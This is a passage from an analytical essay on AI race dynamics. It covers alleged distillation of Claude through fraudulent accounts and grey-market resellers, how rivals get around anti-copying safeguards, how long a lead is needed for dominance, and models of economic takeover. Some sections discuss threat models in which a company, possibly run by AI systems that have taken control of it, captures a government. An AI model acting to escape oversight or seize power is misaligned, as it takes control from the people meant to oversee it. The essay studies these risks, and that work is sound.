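| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The periods differ, so the table is not a reliable ranking. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. If that is right, people who tried Kimi through Moonshot's service may sometimes have been judging Claude. Tests of the downloaded model would not have this problem.

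None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot declined to comment in September, and China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for claims of industrial-scale distillation.

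In June, after Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter to American lawmakers, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, Tian Feng, defended the practice. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports him saying that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the accusations were an attempt to kick away the ladder. His point about the technique is fair, since American companies use it on their own models, but it does not answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

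Anthropic has a commercial interest and has long campaigned for tighter chip export controls, but its accusations have official support. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies, so this may not be fully independent confirmation.

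Large-scale distillation probably took place, but it is harder to establish how much it contributed to any particular model. Epoch roughly estimates that MiniMax's exchanges in February might have come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. That is a lot of data, but it may have replaced data MiniMax could have obtained elsewhere. In July, American officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no evidence for this and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's later evidence concerns Moonshot's conduct and doesn't show how much of K3's performance came from Claude.

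Estimates of what would happen without distillation vary widely. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's outputs give training a good start but are not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, which would be worse for independent developers than for big technology companies with their own data. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay, says the United States could lead by 12 to 24 months, but only if it also closes the loopholes in its chip controls.

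ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones closely. If that is about right, following in all its forms saved them about seven months, and distillation alone probably saved less.

Distillation can start almost as soon as a new model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Collecting the model's answers and training on them takes longer. If the whole process took a month, a leader moving at ten times the old pace would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in ten months.

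### Using the leader's model to build the next one

In Whitfill's argument, a fast follower uses the leader's model, GPT-8, as a researcher to train GPT-9. Distillation copies what the model can already do, but a rival that uses the model for research can discover things that neither company knows yet. Each new release also gives the rival a better researcher, so of the legal ways to catch up, this one is the most likely to speed up along with the leader.

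Chinese developers already seem to do a modest version of this. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal research infrastructure and to advance its work on model architecture, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much faster this made their research.

Whether the follower can take the lead depends on three lengths of time. Suppose the leader needs G months to build each generation and sells each model D months after finishing it. The follower needs F months to build the next generation once it can use that model. The follower then finishes

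D + F − G

months after the leader finishes its own model of the same generation. If the result is negative, the follower is ahead.

Suppose the leader takes six months to build each generation of model and the follower takes five. If the leader sells each model immediately, the follower finishes the next one a month before the leader. If the leader keeps each model to itself for three months, the follower finishes two months after the leader. A follower that is exactly as fast as the leader is always behind by the length of the delay.

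F is probably larger than Whitfill's example suggests. A follower that rents access to GPT-8 still lacks its weights and the methods behind it, so it has to bring its own models up to that level before it can train something better. GPT-8 would help it do this much faster than OpenAI did, but the experiments and training would still require chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would usually take longer than the leader to train each generation, so it would finish later even if the leader sold access to every model immediately.

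Faster research also makes a short delay more effective. To finish the next model before anybody else can start on it, the leader has to hold the current one back for as long as a generation takes. If faster research cuts a generation from three months to nine days, a nine-day delay is enough.

Whitfill's argument about cost is better supported. Epoch says research is the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. A follower that avoids much of this research spending can charge less and stay in business, so it may remain a useful alternative for customers even if it never takes the lead.

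### Whether a ban would work

The leader could sell its model but forbid competitors from using it for AI research. Such a contract offers some protection against companies the leader can sue, which may be why Thinking Machines learned from Kimi instead of Claude. It offers much less against developers abroad. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Chinese developers allegedly obtained hundreds of millions of answers from it.

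A large grey market helped trailing developers distil leading models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes intermediaries who open accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and resell access for as much as 70% to 90% below the official price. Their customers include students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so the market would survive even if every developer stopped distilling. Some intermediaries also sell records of their customers' conversations to developers that want training data. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

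A ban on research use would be even harder to enforce than a ban on distillation, because a request for help with a training program looks like any other programming request. Distillation, by contrast, tends to produce huge numbers of similar requests aimed at a few abilities, and Anthropic has built software to recognise that pattern.

Large-scale research would be easier to notice. The American agencies advise companies to watch for accounts that run around the clock or that carry a whole business's traffic on one subscription. An automated laboratory would fit that description unless it spread its work over many accounts.

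Alibaba's alleged campaign, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, gives a rough idea of how much work a trailing developer could get from a leader's models despite the leader's controls. If a research agent needed one exchange a minute, that traffic could support about 2,000 agents working around the clock. Anthropic had about 30,000 in August 2026. The comparison is very approximate, because exchanges vary in length and Alibaba used much of its traffic for distillation, but 2,000 AI researchers would be a substantial workforce for a trailing developer. A leader that could cut this traffic by 90% would hurt its rivals substantially but not stop them.

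The leader can also make its answers less useful to suspected copyists. The agencies suggest limiting the reasoning a model displays, varying its style or silently sending suspicious users to a weaker model. Anthropic reports some success with Claude Fable, its best generally available model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the top model of another American company, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

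A careful company can protect its newest abilities for a while, but a rival can still learn from the least protected model of similar quality. This matters less if the leader is far ahead, because no other company sells a similar model. Stricter safeguards also inconvenience legitimate customers, particularly security researchers and AI engineers, whose work can look much like a rival's.

### Theft

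A rival that stole the leader's weights would have the finished model without training it, even if the leader had never sold the model or disclosed that it existed. Stolen notes and code would be less immediately useful, because the rival would have to do its own training, but it could learn from them how to build the next model.

After a single theft, a rival with far fewer chips would soon fall behind again. In the earlier example with a weak compute bottleneck, a leader with ten times as many chips as its rival doubles its software efficiency every month, while the rival takes ten months. If the rival stole the leader's weights and methods, their software would be equally efficient at first, but three months later the leader's would be about six and a half times as efficient. The rival would have to steal again every few weeks to stay close.

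One theft at the right time could still matter a lot. Three months with the leader's system might be enough for the rival to repair many of the software flaws the leader could exploit, and perhaps also to build weapons of its own. A leader can reduce the risk by storing its weights in fewer places and letting fewer people near them, but this makes its own research less convenient, and a leader in a hurry may not accept that.

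### Keeping the best model back

A leader can most reliably stop others from using its model by not selling it. Anthropic, for example, gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 under a programme called Project Glasswing, and the general public still had no access in September. By then, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, although it was accusing seven companies of copying its generally available models. It could have missed an attempt made through a partner's account.

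The partners benefited in the meantime. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A leader can therefore use a withheld model to strengthen its partners before its rivals have a comparable one.

But withholding the model did very little to hold back OpenAI. GPT-5.5 came out only sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement and did about as well as Anthropic's model in AISI's simulated attack. Sixteen days is far too short to distil a model and train a new one, and OpenAI had enough chips and good researchers to succeed without copying. Although secrecy protects a leader from copying, a rival can still catch up by having the same ideas at about the same time.

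In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed its Fugu Ultra system performed as well as Mythos by switching between publicly available models, many of them American. If this is correct, customers could get something like a withheld model's performance by combining models that other companies sell. But those companies could cut Sakana off, so Fugu Ultra is a weak basis for checking all of them at once.

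Chinese developers were slower, and scaling01 expected Moonshot to need nearly nine months, which is a little longer than the usual Chinese lag. Withholding may have caused the difference, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell.

Anthropic took the same approach with its next models, offering Fable 5 to the general public with strict cyber safeguards and keeping Mythos 5 for selected users. In June the American government placed export controls on both, and Anthropic shut off access for everybody until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept everybody else from using the models too. The interruption lasted only weeks, too short to show whether Chinese developers would have fallen further behind.

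Other companies can withhold models too, so a leader may not know how large its lead is. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good unreleased systems. A leader that relied on public tests could overestimate its lead and sell its best model to rivals who were closer than it thought.

### What secrecy costs

A company that doesn't sell its best model loses revenue, which it needs to buy chips. How much it loses depends mainly on how good the alternatives are. If a rival releases an equally good model two weeks later, customers have little reason to wait, and the company loses them. Anthropic was in roughly this position after GPT-5.5 came out, at least with customers who wanted cyber skills.

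A leader that is a year ahead can more easily keep its best model to itself, because customers compare what it sells only with what its rivals sell. It can offer a system slightly better than the best alternative, charge well for it, and use a far better one for its own research. Rivals can then distil only the weaker system. Competition therefore puts less pressure on a leader to release its best model as its lead grows, which is also when rivals most need access to it.

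Faster research increases the benefit to the leader of delaying a model's release without much increasing the cost. A one-month delay costs the leader about one month of the extra sales the model would have brought in. If research is ten times faster, that delay keeps rivals from learning about ten months' worth of progress at the old pace, rather than one.

The leader may also get more from its chips by running AI researchers than by serving customers, and those researchers become more valuable as they improve. But customers' payments can buy more chips than serving them uses up, and investors may not fund years of research they never see. A leader with a large stock of chips and cash could keep its models from customers for longer than one that has to pay for its next data centre out of this year's sales.

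Governments may also push companies towards secrecy. Axios reports that after the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, American developers had reason to be wary of showing their most capable models, because the government might step in. If a company reacted by saying less about its best model, it would be harder for rivals to copy the model and for outsiders to tell how far ahead the company was.

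## When a lead in capability becomes power that rivals cannot resist

A leader that keeps a far better model to itself has better software, but its rivals still own their chips, factories and weapons. To impose its will on them, the leader has to find a use for the model that they cannot counter, then finish building or deploying whatever that use requires before they respond.

Suppose the model designs a cheap interceptor that could stop nearly every missile aimed at the leader's country. The design might take a week, but the leader then has to test prototypes, convert factories, obtain metals and fuel, and deploy thousands of interceptors with crews to run them. Rivals can watch much of this by satellite and have a strong reason to act before the defense is complete.

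### What software can shorten

AI can speed up thinking and anything else that happens inside a computer. How much this helps the leader depends on how it plans to gain power.

| Route to power | Steps AI can shorten most | Steps likely to stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into rivals' computers | Finding flaws, writing and running the attack | Reaching machines that are off the network |
| New weapons | Design and simulation | Physical tests, production, training crews |
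| Economic dominance | Invention and management | Factories, energy, raw materials, trade deals |
| Capturing a government | Lobbying, persuasion, running offices | Winning over officials, soldiers and voters |

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Better planning would shorten these times, and robots could eventually shorten them a great deal, but the first robots must come from existing factories.

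The leader also needs people to cooperate. Suppliers can refuse to sell, engineers can resign and officers can disobey. AI weakens this restraint if it can replace the people who might refuse. Forethought considers the case of a small group that seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also includes a possible outcome in which very little happens after somebody builds AGI: bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors soon catch up, and real-world effects arrive gradually enough for governments to cope.

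### How long a lead has to be

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up. He put it at about thirty years in the industrial era, three years if progress becomes ten times as fast, and 0.3 years if it becomes a hundred times as fast. He stood by this conjecture even after correcting his account of how easily a project could keep such a lead.

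Kokotajlo supports the thirty-year figure by rating countries on the Elo scale used for chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and he puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the entire world in 1910. He also points out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that small, technologically advanced nations repeatedly defeated large empires.

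Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and his examples support a narrower claim than the one he needs. He imagines the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910 with its aircraft and tanks already built and its soldiers trained. A leader in AI would start with thirty years' worth of extra designs but roughly the same factories as its rivals. The naval example also shows that rivals with shipyards can respond quickly. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, and Britain launched a larger one with an iron hull the following year. The colonial conquests are better evidence that a technological lead can become power, but many took decades, and the great powers still kept one another in check.

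Converting a thirty-year lead into a 0.3-year lead assumes that everything needed for dominance speeds up together. Suppose instead that research speeds up much more than industry. Forethought estimates that soon after AGI, the world's stock of machines and buildings might double about once a year. At that rate, a leader three years ahead, with research at ten times the old pace, could expand its industry eightfold before its rivals reached its starting point. A leader 0.3 years ahead, with research at a hundred times the old pace, would have the same thirty years' worth of designs but could expand its industry by only about 23% in that time.

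The long end of Kokotajlo's range is therefore much more plausible than the short end, unless the leader finds a weapon that is needed only in small numbers or is entirely software. In a comment on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he suggested testing the conjecture by checking whether the lead needed for dominance had fallen historically as the number of new ideas per year rose, but he did not have the data.

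### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. No other country could make one for just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union took that long even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later. But Japan was already close to defeat, its air defences were weak, and American bombers had bases within range. Historians disagree about how much the bombings contributed to the surrender, since the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week they took place.

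The Soviet Union was a much harder target. Even in 1948, the United States had fewer than a hundred bombs, most about as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. Its bombers were slower than the new jet fighters, so many might not have reached their targets. Destroying several cities would have killed a huge number of people without necessarily disabling Soviet industry or stopping the Soviet army in Europe.

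The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments across eastern Europe or developing its own bomb. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States and its allies flew in supplies for almost a year rather than try to fight their way through. The monopoly may have discouraged an attack on western Europe, but it is hard to know whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked.

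Some of this restraint was a choice. Americans had just finished one war, and few wanted to start another against a recent ally. A more ruthless government might have tried to use its bombs to halt the Soviet project, so the case does not prove that a four-year lead could never have been decisive. The United States also could not mass-produce bombs until after 1950, so if the Soviet Union had taken ten years to catch up, it would have faced a far larger arsenal.

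A lead therefore has to outlast the time needed to produce and deliver enough of the decisive weapon. For AI, part of that time is close to zero. The first hundred atomic bombs took years to build, whereas a leader can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow on the day it finishes training. But if those copies then have to build something physical, the leader still has to wait for factories.

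The monopoly is also evidence against any fixed rule for how long a lead must be to bring dominance. A four-year lead at the ordinary pace of progress in the 1940s brought the United States closer to dominance than Kokotajlo's thirty-year figure would suggest, because the lead was in an unusually powerful weapon. A rival therefore cannot judge how much danger it is in just from how many months it is behind.

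### Companies that capture states

According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. A state already has an army, the power to tax and a large share of the world's industry, while a company has to buy or build everything it needs, watched by a government that can seize it.

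Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the American government if it could take over the government from within. He imagined a company using its technology to lobby and campaign far more effectively than anyone else, and also using some less honest methods. He usually also imagined that the company's AI systems had already gained control of the company.

This route requires few new factories because the state already has the weapons. It does require consent, or a way to manufacture it, and officials may become suspicious before the company has won over enough of them. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for everybody, which suggests that a government could still restrain a leading developer when officials become suspicious. A company would be harder to restrain if the army, the tax office and the police could no longer function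 without its systems.

Christiano's distinction is persuasive early in an acceleration, when a company has excellent software and little else, but it becomes less reliable the longer a government depends on that company.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

A leader might also dominate by growing so much richer that others cannot compete. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage and models two blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work people do.

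The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: x for the quality of their AI, z for how widely they use it and h for the hardware that runs it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are equal and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has faded, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

change in x = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

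change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

The variable y is the gap in income, which depends on the other gaps and on how much ordinary capital each bloc has. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies and invests, and a positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. The parameter β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The parameter μ sets the rate at which a richer leader buys more hardware, and τ measures how much a shortage of hardware slows the spread of AI.

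If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close when λx + λz is below zero and λx·λz is larger than β·ρ. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by about 20% a year if left alone, so that λx·λz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, β·ρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, β·ρ is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower.

When hardware is scarce, the outcome depends on how much the leader reinvests. If capital moves quickly and the quality gap fades by itself, the leader pulls away when β·μ is larger than λx·(λh + μ). Suppose again that the gaps in quality and hardware would each shrink by 20% a year. If μ is 0.01, which corresponds to putting roughly 1% of national income into AI infrastructure, the follower catches up for every value of β that Sytsma considers. If μ is 0.1, a mobilisation on the scale of a major war, the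 leader pulls away for any β above 0.2.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, simulating twenty years each time. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
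| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more common but barely changes how often the gap closes. In the model, the feedback terms determine whether a gap closes, and the head start affects only how large the gap is when those terms become dominant. The middle group is also less alarming than it sounds, since the leader's income in those runs was on average only about 30% higher after twenty years.

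These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose to sample, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs assume that the leader's advantage in AI reinforces itself. Within his ranges, any positive λx makes the gap widen. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Nearly four in five runs with this feedback reached that gap, compared with about one in eighteen without it.

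The upper limit of 0.50 assumes that only the leader automates its research and that a quarter of the resulting software speed-up stays unavailable to the follower. People disagree about whether a lead would last because they disagree about whether that much would stay private. The model is therefore more useful for working out the consequences of each answer than for choosing between them.

The most useful result in *Decisive Economic Advantage* is that in 80 of the 82 runs that reached a hundredfold gap without self-reinforcing AI, the leader turned income into hardware and hardware into more income. In a shorter article with the same title, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 14.5 years for such runs and about 10 years for those with self-reinforcing AI, although the fastest took only three. Rivals would probably respond over a period as long as ten years.

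Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. A strong campaign to restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12% of those with it. Part of the difference comes from his assumption that even the strong campaign lowers λx by 0.06, which leaves most of the feedback in place if the leader's λx is 0.3. A follower that could lower λx further would succeed more often.

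Sytsma acknowledges that an income gap is not the same as power. North Korea's economy is far less than a hundredth the size of the American one, but its nuclear weapons still limit what the United States can do to it. The model also leaves out alliances, third countries and wars.

### Davidson's model of outgrowing the world

In a model published by Forethought, Davidson examines whether a country could reach such a position without attacking anyone. He assumes that AGI automates physical as well as mental work, so a country can use its output to produce more labour, which produces more output. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets larger. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

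Because other countries can trade among themselves, a bloc that wants to outgrow them needs more than half of the world's output. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar gain would take the United States alone to about 70%.

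However, no country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson supposes that a complete break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of total output and could still outgrow the rest, and the threat of a break might win it better terms. If its output doubled every year, the leader would need about nineteen months to recover, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. Davidson points out that recovery would take only weeks if output doubled every week. The losses might also be unequal, and a leader that lost its only source of chip-making machines would probably suffer more than most.

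Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Other countries can copy inventions without repeating the research, and the leader's own companies have good reasons to help them. AGI gives the United States abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. An American company could make a lot of money by having its AI teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

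Davidson thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is the most likely to make that effort, by extending today's controls on AI chips. To stop the spread, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies and risk losing the customers to Chinese ones.

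Members of such a coalition would also have to trust each other. If 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Even a very large lead in output might be temporary, since rivals could catch up once the leader approached the limits of technology. Davidson responds that the leader could first claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would keep its advantage even after its technology had spread.

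A single company would have a harder time. In Davidson's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson still calls the idea of a company overtaking the rest of the world surprisingly plausible, and he became somewhat more open to it after considering what AI might be able to do at the end of a software intelligence explosion.

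In the comments on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo went further and argued that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. Davidson gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips. ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with the second-best developer. Kokotajlo expected the leader to get around this by buying ASML, stealing its secrets or hiring away its staff and suppliers.

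That exchange concerns a single supplier, but the same difficulty applies to both economic models, which describe what a leader could gain if nobody interfered while it grew. The larger and slower the industrial build-up, the more opportunities others have to withhold something it needs.

### Defence with slightly weaker AI

A short lead may matter most in cyberattacks, because they need no new factories. Christiano's view that near-equals would keep each other in check relies on a slightly worse AI protecting almost as well. How well it protects depends on how many weaknesses there are to find and what an attacker can do with one.

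Suppose a rival's networks contain 1,000 serious flaws. The rival's AI finds and repairs 90% of them, while the leader's AI can find those and another 5% of the total. That 5% gives the leader 50 ways in that the rival has missed. If the networks had only ten flaws, the same percentages would give the leader an average of only 0.5.

A flaw does not always give an attacker control of a network. If an intruder faces ten independent barriers and has a 90% chance of passing each one, it gets through all ten in about 35% of attempts. If better defences reduce its chance at each barrier to 70%, it succeeds only about 3% of the time. A defender with somewhat weaker AI can therefore do well if it has several layers of protection and notices failed attempts. The defender also has access to its own code and can disconnect its most important machines. But the attacker can choose among thousands of targets,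 many of which will lack these protections.

Repairs also take time to reach the computers that need them. A web browser may update itself within days, but a hospital or power station can run old software for years. A rival that matches the leader's AI a month later may therefore stay vulnerable for much longer than a month. Firefox's developers used their early access to Mythos Preview to make repairs, but a hostile leader could have used the same weeks to attack.

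It is still uncertain how well a weaker AI would hold off a stronger one in practice, partly because the simulated networks in which Mythos Preview and its rivals succeeded had no active defenders. In his comment on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo was fairly confident that a country further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder for its rivals to attack. He had no test results to support this judgement. If he is right, a large lead would also protect the leader from theft.

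A successful cyberattack could steal secrets, cut off electricity or ruin a rival's training runs, but it could not occupy a country. The victim could repair much of the damage and might respond with missiles whose controls the attacker never reached. Delaying the rival's research might help the leader most, because an extra year could give it time to build weapons or factories that its original lead did not allow.

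### Which checks survive which gap

The table compares three leads of very different sizes. Its judgements are rough and assume the leader is willing to use its advantage.

| Check | A few weeks at today's pace | Three months, with research ten times as fast | Several years, with new factories and weapons in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative for customers | Survives | Survives for work that older models do well | Weak |
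| Defence | Mostly survives, with gaps in cyber | Doubtful in cyber, better against weapons that take time to build | Probably fails |
| Withholding an input or threatening harm | Survives | Probably survives | Survives only if the leader still needs the input or cannot stop the attack |
| Bargaining over the pace | Survives | Depends mainly on inputs and threats | Weak unless a threat remains |

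Cyber defence is the check most likely to fail early. It could fail within weeks if the leader's model finds a new kind of attack and rivals have not repaired their systems. A few weeks' lead in designing missiles or robots would give the leader little advantage, because rivals would probably have similar designs before the leader had built many of its own.

In the middle column, the leader is thirty months ahead, measured at the old pace of progress. Customers who need the best system would not accept a gap that large, but it may not matter to a company that wants help with its accounts, so an alternative supplier could stay in business.

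Rivals' control of an essential input and their ability to do serious physical harm should last longest as checks on the leader, because neither depends on having nearly equal AI. A country that makes the leader's chips has leverage until the leader can make them elsewhere, and a nuclear power can threaten the leader until the leader can find or intercept most of its missiles. Both would take years with today's industry. If AI quickly led to robots that could build more robots, the leader might need only months, and rivals would have to act while the factories were still being built.

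## What rival companies can do about a leader

A company has no weapons and rarely controls the leader's electricity, so it has to influence the leader through customers, staff, partners, governments and public opinion. Few of these routes require AI as good as the leader's, but some are slow. The table gives rough estimates.

| Means | Time needed | Gap it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a close substitute | Weeks, once the rival has the model and the chips | Months for everyday work, weeks for customers who need the best |
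| Hiring the leader's staff | Weeks to months | Large while people do the research, small once AI does |
| Pooling compute or merging | Months to over a year | Whatever the combined compute can make up for |
| Pressing for regulation | Days for an emergency order, years for a law | Any, while the leader still obeys the government |
| Exposing misconduct | Days, once somebody knows about it | Any, if the leader still depends on outsiders |
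| Agreeing on pace | A day for a promise, months for one that others can verify | A few months |

A rival with a good model on sale can quickly take advantage when the leader slows down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next big training run. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. The leader loses sales as a result, but this matters less if it withholds its best model anyway.

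Hiring can change how other companies behave as well as what they know. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works for a trailing one. The evidence is his own impression, and candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. The method also depends on the leader needing people. A company with 30,000 AI agents doing most of its research could lose fifty researchers without slowing down much, although they might be the people who best understood what the agents were doing.

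Merging helps most if it happens early. In the earlier example with a weak compute bottleneck, the leader doubles its software efficiency every month, and a rival with half as many chips does so every two months. Two such rivals that merged on the first day would keep up with the leader. If the deal took six months, the leader's software would by then be 64 times as efficient as at the start, and the rivals' only eight times. The merged company would then match the leader's pace but stay three months behind, unless the partners had found different improvements they could combine.

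Regulation can restrain a leader that is far ahead, but laws take a long time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello. Governments can act faster under powers they already have, as the United States did in June with export controls on two of Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and now wants compulsory testing and an agency that can block dangerous models.

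Companies that ask for regulation also attract suspicion. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, criticised Amodei's plan, arguing that companies with large legal teams could write the rules themselves and shut newcomers out. Companies also lobby against regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

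Exposing misconduct takes little time or money, but rivals seldom know what goes on inside the leader, whereas its staff do. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and a senior colleague who stayed said Coxon was right about the danger. Exposure works only if the accused company fears the consequences. Anthropic publicly accused Chinese developers of distillation in February and the same ones again in September.

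Companies could also agree to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that preceded *Part 2*, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called even the informal support for his essay a cartel.

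### Why a trailing company might give up

A trailing company can do most of this only while it stays in the race, and sometimes leaving early makes sense. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when a small head start is enough to drive a rival away.

In the paper's first model, two companies compete for one patent. The longer a company has been doing research, the more likely it is to make the discovery on any given day. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one company's research, but if both carried on to the end, both would expect to lose money. One company starts slightly earlier than the other.

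The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even if the rival never quits. From then on the leader is certain to stay, so the rival has to leave or lose money. Both companies can foresee this, so the rival leaves at the start. This holds however small the head start is, and even if the rival would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery.

The rival has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite, rather than just hope for a lucky win. This can happen when research has separate stages. If the companies need a preliminary invention before they can work on the final product, a rival that makes that invention first moves ahead, and the former leader may quit instead.

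A rival can also overtake the leader if the leader sees the rival's progress only after a delay. In the model of this case, each company can do nothing, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Neither knows what the other is doing until the next period.

| Rival's position | What the rival does | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Level, near the finish | Advances two steps | Advances two steps |
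| One step behind, near the finish | Quits or advances two steps, at random | Advances one or two steps, at random |
| Two or more steps behind | Quits | Advances one step at a time |

For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps at once cost 22. The leader is three steps from the finish and the rival four. The equations give a 95% chance that the rival quits and a 21% chance that the leader sprints. If the patent is worth 200, the chance that the leader sprints rises to 72%. But if the rival is two steps behind, it quits no matter how much the patent is worth. So a huge prize for the first superintelligent AI would not by itself keep a distant rival in the race.

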